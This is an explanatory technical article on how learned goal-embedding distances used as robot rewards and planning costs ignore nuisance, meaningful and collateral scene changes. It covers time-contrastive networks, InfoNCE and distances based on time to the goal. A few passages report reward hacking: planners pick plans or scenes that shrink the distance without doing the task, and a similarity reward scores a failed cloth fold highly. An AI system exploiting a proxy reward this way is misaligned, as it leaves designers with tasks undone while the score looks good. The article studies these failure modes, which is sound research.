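# What learned goal-embedding distances ignore: nuisance changes, meaningful changes and harmful ones

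## What is a goal-embedding distance, and what does it mean for one to ignore a change?

A goal-embedding distance measures how far the scene in front of a robot is from a scene that somebody wants. The designer gives the goal as a picture, for instance a photograph of the finished job. A neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a vector, its embedding. In LeWorldModel, a small research system that much recent work examines, the encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The robot runs its current camera view and the goal picture through the same encoder and compares the results. With f for the encoder, o for the current observation and g for the goal image, the distance is

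d(o, g) = ‖f(o) − f(g)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two vectors. The recipe varies a little: many planners square the length, and some add up the absolute differences number by number. In every version two whole scenes come down to one figure. Some differences between the scenes move that figure a lot and others hardly at all, and designers seldom write down which should do which. The training of the encoder settles it. To say that the distance "ignores" a change is shorthand for the figure staying nearly where it was.

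### One number, two jobs

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring reward. Defining the reward by hand is hard for a job like putting a pair of shoes in a box. The negative distance to the goal embedding can serve as the reward instead, so that the reward rises as the scene gets closer to the goal picture. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, train robot policies this way. They learn the encoder from demonstration videos, average the embeddings of the final frames, and use the negative distance to that average as the reward. They feed the encoder a graph of detected objects instead of the raw picture, because rewards learned directly from images can change with background, viewpoint and texture. They also add a separate success detector, because a scene's embedding can be close to the goal embedding even when the task hasn't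 been completed.

The distance can also rank plans. A latent world model predicts how the embedding will change when the agent acts, without generating future images, so a planner can test actions before the robot moves. Most planners in this literature search with the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. The world model predicts the final embedding for each sequence, and the planner scores the sequence by the distance from that embedding to the goal embedding. The planner then keeps the best few sequences and refits the distribution to them. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan and takes a new picture, and the planner searches again from there.

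*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes such a planner on real robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. Given two intermediate pictures and a final one as goals, the arms picked up a cup and put it in place in 8 of 10 trials in each laboratory. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked across their experiments. They attribute this sensitivity to the world model, which must infer the direction of the arm's axes from the picture alone, so the sensitivity does not isolate the effect of the distance.

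Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, point out that the designer can set a new task by swapping the goal image, without training a new reward predictor. But Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, observe that only the distance ranks the candidate plans, whereas success depends on physical quantities, such as whether the hand and the objects lie within a few centimetres of their goal positions. The planner therefore favours plans that reduce the distance, even when they make no progress toward the goal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos show this in a toy world where a ball may have to pass through a doorway to reach its goal. The ball can look close to the goal even when a wall separates them. Planning on the raw distance reached 21 of 25 goals in the ball's own room and 6 of 25 in the other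 room.

### Why not compare the pixels?

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf to match a photograph its designer took the day before. Since then, somebody has nudged the camera and the lamp has dimmed. A glass near the arm's path is still upright, as it was in the photograph, but a careless movement would tip it over.

The simplest distance would skip the encoder and compare the two pictures pixel by pixel, but a change in lighting can then count for more than a misplaced mug. In an invented example, a picture of 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels. If the dimmer lamp lowers each of them by 10 brightness levels out of 255, the squared differences add up to about 5 million. A mug in the wrong place changes perhaps 800 pixels, 400 where it is and 400 where it should be. At 60 levels each, that adds up to only 2.9 million. The nudged camera would increase the distance further by shifting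 every edge in the picture. Against a plain background, the pixel distance is also the same whether the mug is just beside its proper place or at the far end of the table, because the two silhouettes don't overlap in either case, so the distance can't be used to tell which way to move the mug.

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) argued early that similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and used the negative distance between codes as the reward. When they varied only the reward in a simulated pushing task, the agent learned faster from the distance between codes than from the mean squared pixel difference. On a real arm that pushed a puck, their method left the puck an average of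 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that worked with pixels. That baseline also learned its policy from raw images, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, and the simulated comparison is better evidence of the reward's effect.

Compression does not by itself sort the mug from the lamp, though. An autoencoder's training error covers the whole picture, brightness included.

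### Nuisance to whom?

For this designer, the shifted camera and the dim lamp are nuisance changes, differences between two images that the distance should ignore. A change in the mug's position is a meaningful change, which the distance should register. If the arm tips the glass over, that is a collateral change, one that the agent causes on the way to the goal but that the task doesn't require. Whether it is also meaningful depends on whether the designer minds, which can't be determined from the photograph.

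These labels depend on the task, so they can't be determined from the pixels alone. If the task were to put the mug away and leave the lamp on, the same drop in brightness could mean failure. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) formally defines a nuisance as a random variable that affects the data but is statistically independent of the task variable, so the same images have different nuisances when the task variable changes. *Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that telling the time of day from a photograph requires brightness and identifying a bird requires colour, yet common training recipes vary both as if neither mattered.

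Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested how much an encoder depends on the purpose it is trained for. They pasted small pictures of objects at random positions onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes. They then trained one network to classify the photograph and another to classify the pasted object. Finally, they replaced either the photograph or the object while keeping the other fixed, and measured how far the embedding moved relative to the average distance between the embeddings of two random images.

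| Network learned to name | New photograph, same object | Same photograph, new object |
|---|---|---|
| the photograph | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| the pasted object | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Each network became nearly insensitive to whatever its labels did not depend on. Another network, trained to label photographs without pasted objects, scored 0.21 for a new object. It was more sensitive to the objects than the network that had seen them throughout training but did not need them to predict its labels, so training had caused that network to ignore them.

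Those networks had labels to learn from. Encoders for robots often don't, so the training scheme has to determine in some other way which differences matter. Contrastive training uses pairs of images, pulling the embeddings of positive pairs together and pushing those of negative pairs apart. If the designer pairs the shelf under a bright lamp with the same shelf under a dim one as positives, training makes the distance less sensitive to brightness. The distance tends to stay sensitive to whatever distinguishes the negatives. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) warn in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that the usual pairs carry hidden assumptions, for example that colour is irrelevant, and that such encoders can do poorly when a task has to separate red cars from yellow ones. *A Survey on Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2020) describes a similar problem with rotation.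 Ignoring it may help with aerial photographs but hurts when the task is to find which way up a photograph goes. Time-contrastive networks apply the method to robot video by choosing pairs according to when the frames were recorded.

### Putting a number on it

Invariance is the property that a given change leaves the embedding, and so the distance, nearly unmoved. The measure in the table makes it a matter of degree. Take a scene o, make one isolated change c, and divide the shift in the embedding by the typical distance between unrelated scenes o and o′:

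s(c) = average ‖f(o) − f(c(o))‖ ÷ average ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖

A value of 0 means the embedding is completely invariant to the change, and a value near 1 means the change moves the embedding about as far as switching to a different scene would. The division is necessary because the raw units are arbitrary. Doubling every number in every embedding would double all the shifts without changing the ranking of plans.

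Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, took such measurements on LeWorldModel in Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. They re-rendered 4,000 scenes, changing one thing each time, and compared the resulting shifts in the embedding with the median distance between unrelated scenes, 19.7. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, about 4% of that median, and moving the disc by one pixel shifted it by 0.28, about 1.4%. Moving the block by 16 pixels produced a shift of 59% of the median, and moving it by 32 pixels produced one of 88%.

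A ratio means little without the size of the change, because the ratio for the block's position is 4% or 88%, depending on how far the block moves. The ratio also depends on which unrelated scenes are used for comparison. Pictures of a single tabletop will usually lie closer together than pictures of a hundred kitchens, so the same dim lamp gives a higher ratio when compared against the tabletop pictures. The change also has to be made in isolation, which is easy in a simulator but awkward with real photographs, where a dog breed may come with a snowy background. Editing existing images is a way around this. *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026) compares flips, crops and colour changes across several pretrained networks, measuring each against the average distance to a random image. Colour changes moved the embeddings further than flips and crops did.

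By the triangle inequality, d(o, g) cannot change by more than the embedding shifts, so the distance ignores any change that shifts the embedding only a tiny amount. It may also ignore a change that shifts the embedding a lot, because the new embedding can be as far from the goal as the old one.

### Three ways to ignore a glass

Suppose the arm tips the glass over and the distance barely changes. The designer would want to know why, because the fix depends on the cause.

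The encoder may not have encoded the glass, in which case an upright glass and a tipped one give practically the same embedding. No later processing can then tell them apart; only a different encoder or a different view would help. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small model trained to read a known quantity, such as an object's position, from the frozen embedding. If the probe fails, the information is probably missing, although a linear probe can also miss information that the embedding holds in a nonlinear form. Coarse encoding is a milder version of this problem. Hara and Suzuki used linear regression to read the position of the robot's hand from LeWorldModel's embeddings in a cube-stacking task. The median error was 3.2 cm, while their success criterion allows 2 cm. Features from three frozen pretrained encoders did little better on the whole, with errors between 2.1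 and 4.0 cm.

The embedding may also encode whether the glass has tipped but give it little weight. Imagine an embedding of two numbers, one that changes by 10 when the mug moves from table to shelf and one that changes by 0.1 when the glass tips. A probe can recover the state of the glass perfectly by multiplying the second number by ten. The distance doesn't rescale the numbers, so while the mug is still on the table, tipping the glass raises the distance to the goal only from 10 to 10.0005. The designer could fix this by scaling up the second number, without changing the encoder. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that something like this happens in LeWorldModel. They use the term "metric leverage" for a direction's average contribution to squared distance in embedding space. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent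 World Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes between what can be decoded from an embedding and whether the distance ranks plans correctly.

The remaining possibility is saturation, where the distance has already flattened out and further change adds almost nothing. In Push-T, the block's first 16 pixels of displacement raised the distance to 59% of the yardstick, and the next 16 added only 29 points. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) measured a distance in a simulated two-room world that stays almost flat between 80 and 300 units of separation, although a probe reads positions from the same embeddings almost perfectly. While the mug is far from the shelf, its displacement may hold the distance near its maximum, where a tipped glass can add little. The same glass might add much more once the mug is in place and the rest of the scene matches the photograph. A designer who checks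 for this has to tip the glass at both stages, because the result at one could be wrong for the other.

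## What does training on camera views and moments in time teach a distance to ignore?

Whether a tipped glass changes the distance depends a good deal on which images the training compared. This is fairly easy to trace in time-contrastive training, which uses one rule to choose pairs. Frames from the same moment are positives and frames from other moments are negatives, so nobody has to label what the frames show.

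Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Time-Contrastive Networks*. They wanted a robot to learn a task, such as pouring, from a video of a person doing it. The embedding therefore had to match a human hand filmed from one side with a robot gripper filmed from another, while still distinguishing a full cup from an empty one.

### Two phones and a clock

In the pouring videos, one person pours while filming from their own point of view, and a second phone moves freely around them. An app synchronizes the two recordings, so each moment is captured in two images that differ in angle, scale, blur, background and what blocks the view.

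Each comparison then involves three frames. The anchor a comes from one phone. The positive p comes from the other phone at the same instant. The negative n comes from a different time in the same recording. Training pushes the encoder f towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where m is a margin, 0.2 in these experiments. The triplet loss is the amount by which a triple misses this condition:

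L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

A triple that already meets the condition contributes nothing, so training stops adjusting the encoder on its account.

The source of the negatives also affects what the encoder learns. Sermanet and colleagues took all of theirs from the same recording as the anchor. A frame from a second later shows the same cups, table and person, so the encoder can separate it from the anchor only by detecting the little that has changed, perhaps the tilt of the bottle. A frame from another kitchen would be far easier to separate, because the wallpaper alone might be enough to distinguish it.

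They also tried a version that needs only one camera. The positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negatives are more than 0.4 seconds away. This version can train on any ordinary video, but frames at most 0.2 seconds apart show nearly the same view, so the pairs do little to teach the encoder to ignore changes in camera view.

### Following one change through the loss

Suppose an embedding has one number that tracks the mug and another that tracks the camera. Between the anchor and the negative, the mug's number changes by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared distance. Between the two phones, the camera's number changes by 0.4, which adds 0.16. If the negative comes from the anchor's own phone, the left side of the condition is 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.25, so the triple misses the condition by 0.11. Training can fix this by making the camera's number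 change less or the mug's change more. If the negative comes from the other phone, the camera's number adds 0.16 to both sides and cancels out. As long as the phones don't move, sensitivity to the camera can raise the loss but can't lower it, so training suppresses whatever varies within positive pairs.

Training needn't remove all sensitivity to the camera, though. Once the camera's number has shrunk to 0.2, it adds only 0.04, which brings the total to 0.24. That is below 0.25, so the triple stops contributing to training.

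The mug is in the same place for both phones and in a different place a second later, so encoding its position lowers the loss. But when a hand carries a mug to a shelf, the hand, sleeve, shadow and mug all move together. An encoder that encodes the hand strongly enough can clear the margin without encoding the mug. Training therefore only guarantees that the encoder keeps a feature if it needs that feature to tell an anchor from its negatives.

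The loss doesn't determine how the encoder treats anything that stays the same across all three frames, such as the colour of the mug, because it adds nothing to either distance. This includes anything that never varies in the training data and, when negatives come from the same recording, anything that never varies within a recording. The pouring videos contained many different cups, but each recording showed the same cup throughout, so the loss never compared two cups. How the encoder treats such differences depends on other things, such as the layers that Sermanet and colleagues took from a network already trained to recognise photographs. They found that the embedding aligned different cups, and even human and robot bodies, and called this "somewhat surprising". They hypothesised that objects with a similar function and appearance align naturally, which may well be right, but the loss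 doesn't guarantee it.

For the mug, camera, lamp and glass, the rule works out as follows.

| Difference | Two phones, same moment | Same recording, other moment | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | differs | same | suppresses it |
| Mug on table or on shelf | same | differs | keeps it where needed |
| One phone's picture darker than the other's | differs | same | suppresses it |
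| Lamp dims during the recording | same | differs | keeps it where needed |
| Lamp dimmer on another day | same | same | leaves it open |
| Glass tips in view of both phones | same | differs | keeps it where needed |
| Glass tips in view of one phone only | differs | differs | pulls both ways |
| Glass stands upright throughout | same | same | leaves it open |

Sermanet and colleagues count lighting among the nuisances that their training removes. Their argument works for light that differs between the phones, such as glare from one side. But if the lamp slowly dims, both phones record the change, and the brightness becomes a timestamp that helps to separate the frames. The designer's goal photograph dates from the day before, and the lamp has changed since. Each training triple comes from a single recording, so training never compares that photograph with a current image.

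If the glass never tips in the footage, the loss leaves open whether the distance registers tipping. For the robot experiment, Sermanet and colleagues deliberately filmed people moving cups around, tipping them over and spilling beads, to cover events the robot might encounter. In such clips, tipping can help separate two moments. The distance may still not register it, because the hand that knocks the glass over also moves, and that movement could be enough to separate them. And if the arm hides the glass from one phone, the two pictures of the same moment differ in what they show of the glass, which can lead training to suppress that information.

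### Chasing a demonstration

The pouring robot did not use a single goal image. It followed a video, with a new goal at every time step. If v_t is the embedding of frame t of the human demonstration and w_t is the embedding of what the robot's camera sees at step t, the reward is

R = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(γ + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

where α and β are weights and γ is a small constant. The squared term dominates when the robot is far off. It fades near the goal, however, because the slope of a square shrinks to zero. The second term, which resembles what statisticians call a Huber loss, keeps its slope for longer. With both weights at 1 and γ at 0.0001 (invented values), the two slopes at a distance of 2 are 4 and about 1. At a distance of 0.05 they are 0.1 and 0.98, so the second term now does nearly all the work of the last fine adjustments.

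Both terms depend only on the distance, so neither can recover a change that the encoder has suppressed. Matching by time step also means that a robot that pours perfectly but two seconds late loses reward, because it is always compared with the wrong frame.

### What the pouring videos showed

For the first test, Sermanet and colleagues trained on a small set of 133 recordings, each about five seconds long (11 minutes in total). They used another 17 for validation and 30 for testing. For each frame of a test video, they found the frame of another video with the nearest embedding. They then checked whether the two frames came from the same stage of the pour (the alignment error) and whether they agreed on five attributes, such as whether the hand was touching the container (the classification error). This tests the distance more directly than a probe would, because the distance determines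 which frame is nearest.

| Embedding | Alignment error | Average over five attributes | Hand touches container | Liquid is flowing | Recipient has liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frame | 28.1% | 54.2% | 49.9% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| Photograph recognition, no video training | 29.8% | 51.9% | 47.4% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8% | 27.0% | 17.2% | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| One camera, triplet loss | 25.8% | 24.3% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 31.9% |
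| Two cameras, triplet loss | 18.8% | 21.4% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Two cameras, n-pairs loss | 18.1% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 24.7% | 35.5% |
| Two cameras, lifted loss | 18.0% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 17.9% | 27.7% |

Shuffle and learn, an earlier method, trains a network to recognise whether frames are in the right order. The n-pairs and lifted losses are alternatives to the triplet loss.

Adding a second camera clearly improves the averages, but the gain varies by attribute. With two cameras, the error falls to about 8% on hand contact and to 9 or 10% on whether the container is within pouring distance. The second camera brings no reliable improvement on whether the receiving cup has any liquid in it. On that attribute, the three embeddings trained on two cameras err 28 to 36% of the time, compared with 31.9% for one camera and 48% for a random frame. Shuffle and learn, at 28.0%, has a lower error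 than two of the three.

That pattern is roughly what one would expect from the loss. The hand moves for much of the recording and is large in the picture, so it nearly always helps to tell two moments apart. The liquid in the cup changes for only part of the five seconds, and the container is tilting during that time as well. Some of the training videos also used opaque cups, which hide the liquid or make it hard to see, though the test videos had only clear ones. But the hand may be in much the same place before and after the pour, leaving the liquid as the main difference between those frames. That may be why the error is still well below chance. Sermanet and colleagues did not test these explanations, and a little water in a clear cup may simply be hard to see.

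For the robot experiment, the researchers trained a new encoder on about an hour of video: twenty minutes of people pouring, twenty of people handling cups in other ways, and twenty of robot arms with cups. They then gave a real seven-joint arm one video of a person pouring liquid and let it practise with orange beads. They measured success by the weight of beads in the receiving cup. With the two-camera embedding, the arm was pouring consistently after 10 rounds of 10 attempts. It failed to learn the task with any of the other embeddings, including the one-camera version, which had trained on the same footage. Each result is an average over four runs. With a different demonstration, the two-camera embedding needed 20 rounds.

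This is good evidence that the second camera mattered for the reward. The demonstration came from a third-person view unlike the robot's own, so if the distance had still responded to viewpoint, much of it would have reflected the difference between cameras. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the reward, because the learning algorithm also received the embedding as part of its description of the robot's state, and a better embedding could have helped there too.

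The experiment is weaker evidence that the distance is sensitive to what is in the cup. The demonstration specifies where the container should be and how far it should tilt at each moment. A robot that copies those will get most of the beads into the cup, even if the beads barely affect the distance. In early attempts the arm missed the cup and spilled a large share of the beads. The score counted those beads only as missing weight, so it doesn't show how the spill affected the distance.

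A separate experiment, in which a robot copied human poses, tested whether the viewpoint invariance extends to new camera positions. The training cameras stood at 0, 60 and 120 degrees around the person. At 30, 90 and 150 degrees, the error rose but stayed below that of a model trained only on human-labelled poses. However, without human labels, the model predicted the robot's shoulder pan, the sideways swing of the arm, worse than random guessing did. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a person turning on the spot looks much the same on video as a camera circling them, so training the model to ignore camera position might also make it less sensitive to the person's rotation.

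### A proof about what pairs share

The three-way rule so far rests on reading one loss. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved something closely related for a more widely used loss, InfoNCE. Take K images and make two views of each, with embeddings z and z′. For image i the loss is

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z_j′)/τ) ]

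Here sim measures similarity and can be the negative distance, and the sum runs over all K images. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner of image i from the batch. With a similarity of 0.9 to the partner, 0.5 to the only other candidate and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.02. If the two are equally similar, it is 0.69. Unlike the triplet loss, this loss has no margin beyond which it stops pushing the similarities apart.

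With very many negatives, minimising InfoNCE comes close to minimising

E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² − H(f(x))

where x and x′ are the two views, E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly the embeddings spread out. The theorem concerns this second expression. It treats each image as a rendering of hidden variables of two kinds. Content c is identical in both views of every pair, and style s may change between them. Under the theorem's assumptions, any encoder that minimises the expression satisfies f(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The embedding then holds all of the content and nothing of the style beyond what the content itself predicts.

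An encoder that depends only on content maps both views to the same point, so its first term is zero, and it can still spread its outputs evenly enough to reach the maximum entropy. Any other minimiser must therefore also have a first term of zero and maximum entropy. It cannot depend on style, because some pairs would then land on different points and the first term would be above zero. It also cannot merge different contents, because its outputs would then not be spread evenly enough to reach the maximum entropy.

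The assumptions are demanding:

- Rendering is smooth and invertible, so each picture corresponds to exactly one state of the scene. An arm that hides the glass breaks this, because upright and tipped then give the same picture.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of them can occur.
- Content never changes within a pair. Every style variable sometimes does, and when it changes it can take any value in some neighbourhood of the old one.
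- The embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are content variables.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the global minimum.

Style may depend on content, which earlier results of this kind mostly ruled out.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the pouring robot, because the negatives in its training came from the same recording. Training therefore didn't push the embeddings of different kitchens or cups apart. The theorem also allows an h that gives the glass's tilt almost no weight in the distance, so even an embedding that fully satisfies the theorem can give the designer a poor reward.

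In a synthetic test with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content from the embedding with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, R² was 0.06 or 0.07 when all the variables were independent. It rose to 0.37 when variables of the same kind were correlated, and to 0.80 when content also influenced style.

Results on rendered images of three-dimensional objects fit the theory less well. When the two views were small crops of the same picture, the embedding captured the background colour perfectly and almost nothing else. The theory counts the object as content, so the embedding should have captured what kind of object it was, which no crop can change. But the score for the object's kind was 0.14, about what guessing among the seven kinds would give. Apparently the background colour was enough to match the views,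 so the embedding learned little else. When the researchers also distorted the colours, this shortcut no longer worked. The score for the object's kind rose to 1.00, and the score for background colour fell to 0.02. An easier cue may also explain why the liquid in the cup was captured poorly.

If the two images of a pair differ in something that matters, that thing counts as style by definition, and the better the training works, the more thoroughly it disappears from the embedding. Von Kügelgen and colleagues caution that the way pairs are made implicitly decides what counts as content, and they urge particular care in medical imaging. With robot video, this can happen unintentionally. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that nearby frames may fall on either side of a change of contact. In the one-camera scheme, a finger that is 2 millimetres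 from the glass in one frame and touching it 0.2 seconds later gives a positive pair, and training pulls the two embeddings together. The survey also describes the opposite error, in which frames far apart in time show equivalent states because somebody paused or repeated an action. Those frames become negatives, so the encoder can lower the loss only by registering some incidental difference, perhaps a shadow that has moved across the table.

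### What newer systems compare

Researchers still train on synchronised cameras, but much of the recent work doesn't use them to learn a goal distance. *AnyViewDex* (2026) uses InfoNCE to train an embedding on several camera views of the same simulated state, then feeds the embedding to a control policy. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) pulls together transitions seen from different cameras when the actions that follow are similar, so it uses the recorded actions to judge what two views share. Sharma and Hogervorst's *Cross-View World Models* (2026) uses no contrastive loss and trains a model to predict what one camera will see from what another has seen. *MVR* (2026) builds rewards from several views, but it compares the videos with a text description of the task.

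Time-contrastive rewards have moved to ordinary one-camera video, which is much more plentiful. This makes the choice of negatives and the editing of frames more important. *Ag2Manip* (2024) removes the human from every frame of the training videos and fills in the background. This might help because, as the pouring results suggest, a moving hand is the easiest way to tell two moments apart. Without the hand, the encoder has to rely on the objects.

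For tasks that take two hands, this removed too much. *Ag2x2* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) erased the hands in the same way but gave the encoder their positions as four extra numbers. It rewarded two simulated arms for how similar the scene was to a goal image, relative to how similar the starting scene had been. Over 13 tasks with nine runs each, the arms succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% without the hand positions and 63.2% with rewards written by experts. The weakest task was putting a cube into a microwave, which worked in two runs out of nine. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the container's movement, which changes the image so much that it overshadows the cube's position, even though a designer would call both changes meaningful.

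Their loss also gives each anchor a negative from a different video, in addition to a distant frame from the same video. Anything that stays constant within a video, including the room and its lighting, can help separate the anchor from this added negative, so training encourages the embedding to keep it. The original scheme lacked this incentive. The change may make the distance more sensitive to the lamp, which would be unhelpful for this designer, whose goal photograph comes from another day.

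*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses negatives from other videos, but counters this by distorting the images. It compares five-frame clips and varies the crop and colours separately for each clip, so framing and brightness differ within positive pairs. It flips all clips from one video the same way, which preserves the difference between left and right. It also uses reversed clips as negatives. A reversed clip shows the same things as the original, so the network can tell the two apart only by the direction of movement.

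Yang and colleagues also stopped using similarity as the reward. Their system finds the clip of a successful demonstration that best matches what the robot has just done. It gives one point when that clip comes later in the demonstration than any previous match and the match is strong enough to trust. The robot can therefore work at its own pace, unlike the pouring arm. Rewarding raw similarity did worse across the nine simulated tasks. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one, but 1.89 times as much without the confidence check. The exact ratios from a single pair don't mean much, but they do show similarity rewarding a failure. The reward never goes below zero, so a robot that knocks over a glass loses nothing unless the accident spoils a later match. The researchers also expect trouble with small changes of contact and large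 changes of viewpoint.

In *CORE*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed which frames are paired. Their positives are the final frames of different successful attempts at the same task. The negatives are earlier frames, final frames of other tasks and, where available, final frames of failed attempts. They average the successful endings into a goal embedding and give it to a policy as an input, not as a reward. This raised one policy's success rate from 81.7% to 85.6% over 39 simulated tasks. The contrastive loss didn't produce this gain alone. Training also used two other signals, one for the time left to the goal and one for whether a frame shows a successful ending. Without them, the policy's success rate on the nine hardest tasks was 63.4%, slightly below the 64.2% it reached with no goal embedding.

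When videos are paired by outcome, what training suppresses depends on how the designer defines success. If every attempt that leaves a glass on its side is labelled a failure, the tipped glass can help separate negatives from positives. If the person sorting the videos looks only at the mug, some successful attempts will end with the glass upright and others with it tipped. Training then treats those endings as positives for each other and pulls them together.

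## What does a distance that estimates time to the goal ignore?

In time-contrastive training, once a frame from one second later and a frame from five seconds later both clear the margin, the loss no longer depends on which is farther away. A robot moving toward a goal needs that ordering to tell whether its last movement helped. Later methods therefore train the distance to estimate how long it takes to get from one scene to another. A difference between the current scene and the goal picture then counts according to how long it takes to remove.

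### Counting steps with an embedding

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, took the idea from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. Suppose every step costs 1 until the scene matches the goal, and a discount γ slightly below 1 shrinks the cost of each later step. A scene n steps from the goal then has the value

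V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Apart from the minus sign, this value is a discounted count of the remaining steps. The method (VIP) sets it equal to the negative distance −‖f(o) − f(g)‖, so training has to arrange the embeddings so that distances match this count.

Take a video clip with first frame o₀ and last frame g, treat g as the goal, and write D(o) for ‖f(o) − f(g)‖. With o and o′ for two consecutive frames on the way there, the loss is

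(1 − γ) · E[D(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γD(o′) − D(o))]

The paper's final equation gives the two distances in the exponential opposite signs, but its derivation leads to this version. The left-hand term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The right-hand term grows when a frame's distance to the goal, D(o), falls below 1 + γD(o′), where o′ is the next frame. The two terms balance where D(o) = 1 + γD(o′). With γ at 0.99, the frame just before the goal gets a distance of 1, the one before that 1.99, and so on back to the start. The loss contains no actions, so Ma and colleagues could train on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday life.

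They call this implicit time contrast. The loss can be rearranged to resemble InfoNCE, except that the positive for the goal frame is the first frame of the clip, the one farthest from it in time. The frames in between spread out only because the loss requires each to be one step farther from the goal than the next. As with the pouring robot, the loss doesn't determine how the encoder treats anything that stays the same throughout a clip. A steadily dimming lamp is even more useful here than in that example, because it makes it easier to count the steps between two frames.

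The robot's reward for a step is the drop in distance, D(oₜ) − D(oₜ₊₁). Without discounting, these rewards add up to D(start) − D(end) over an attempt, because the intermediate distances cancel. If the arm knocks a glass over and then sets it upright, it loses some reward and gets it back. If the glass stays down, the total is lower only to the extent that the tipped glass increases the distance for the last image.

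VIP's encoder was trained on the human videos and then frozen. Using its reward, a standard planner solved about 30% of the researchers' tasks, and about 45% when it could search longer. Other pretrained encoders did worse with longer search. Ma and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking, in which the planner found scenes that scored well without completing the task.

However, a discounted step count has an upper limit. With γ at 0.99, it can never exceed 100, and a goal 400 steps away already scores 98. A goal that takes very long to reach therefore gets nearly the same score as an impossible one. This is saturation again, but here it comes from the training target itself.

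### From a contrastive score to a travel time

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance without that ceiling, and one that also works when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Imagine that an agent starts in state s and that after every step there is a chance of 1 − γ that the clock stops. Let p(g | s) be the probability that the agent is in state g when that happens:

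p(g | s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · P(the agent is in g after k steps, starting from s)

Contrastive training can estimate this. The positives are pairs of a state and a later state from the same recording, drawn with the same stopping rule. The negatives pair the state with goals from elsewhere in the data. With enough data, the best possible score for a pair (leaving out the actions, which Myers and colleagues also feed in) is

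f(s, g) = log [ p(g | s) ÷ (C · p(g)) ]

where p(g) is how common g is in the data overall and C is an arbitrary constant. The score is high when g follows s more often than chance would suggest. It isn't yet a distance, because it depends on how common the goal is, and a state's score with itself can be anything. Subtracting one score from another fixes both problems:

f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [ p(g | g) ÷ p(g | s) ]

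The constant and p(g) cancel, and for s = g the result is zero. Myers and colleagues call this the successor distance. Where the agent can choose its actions, they define it as the smallest value that any policy π (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve:

d(s, g) = min over π of log [ p^π(g | g) ÷ p^π(g | s) ]

It helps to split the journey at the moment of first arrival. To be in g when the clock stops, the agent first has to get there, which takes T steps, and then has to be there when the clock stops. The probability of being in g is therefore the average of γᵀ, counting zero if the agent never arrives, times p(g | g). Dividing by p(g | g) leaves

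d(s, g) = min over π of −log E[γᵀ]

This distance is therefore a travel time on a logarithmic scale. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The factors for the two legs of a route through a waypoint w multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. The best route from s to g can't be worse than the one through w. Myers and colleagues prove that the inequality also holds in environments with randomness.

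An invented example shows how chance affects the distance. Suppose an attempt reaches the goal in 10 steps half the time and otherwise fails for good. The average arrival time is infinite, which is useless for comparing plans. With γ at 0.99, the successor distance is −log(0.5 × 0.99¹⁰) = 0.79, about the same as for an attempt that always reaches the goal in 79 steps.

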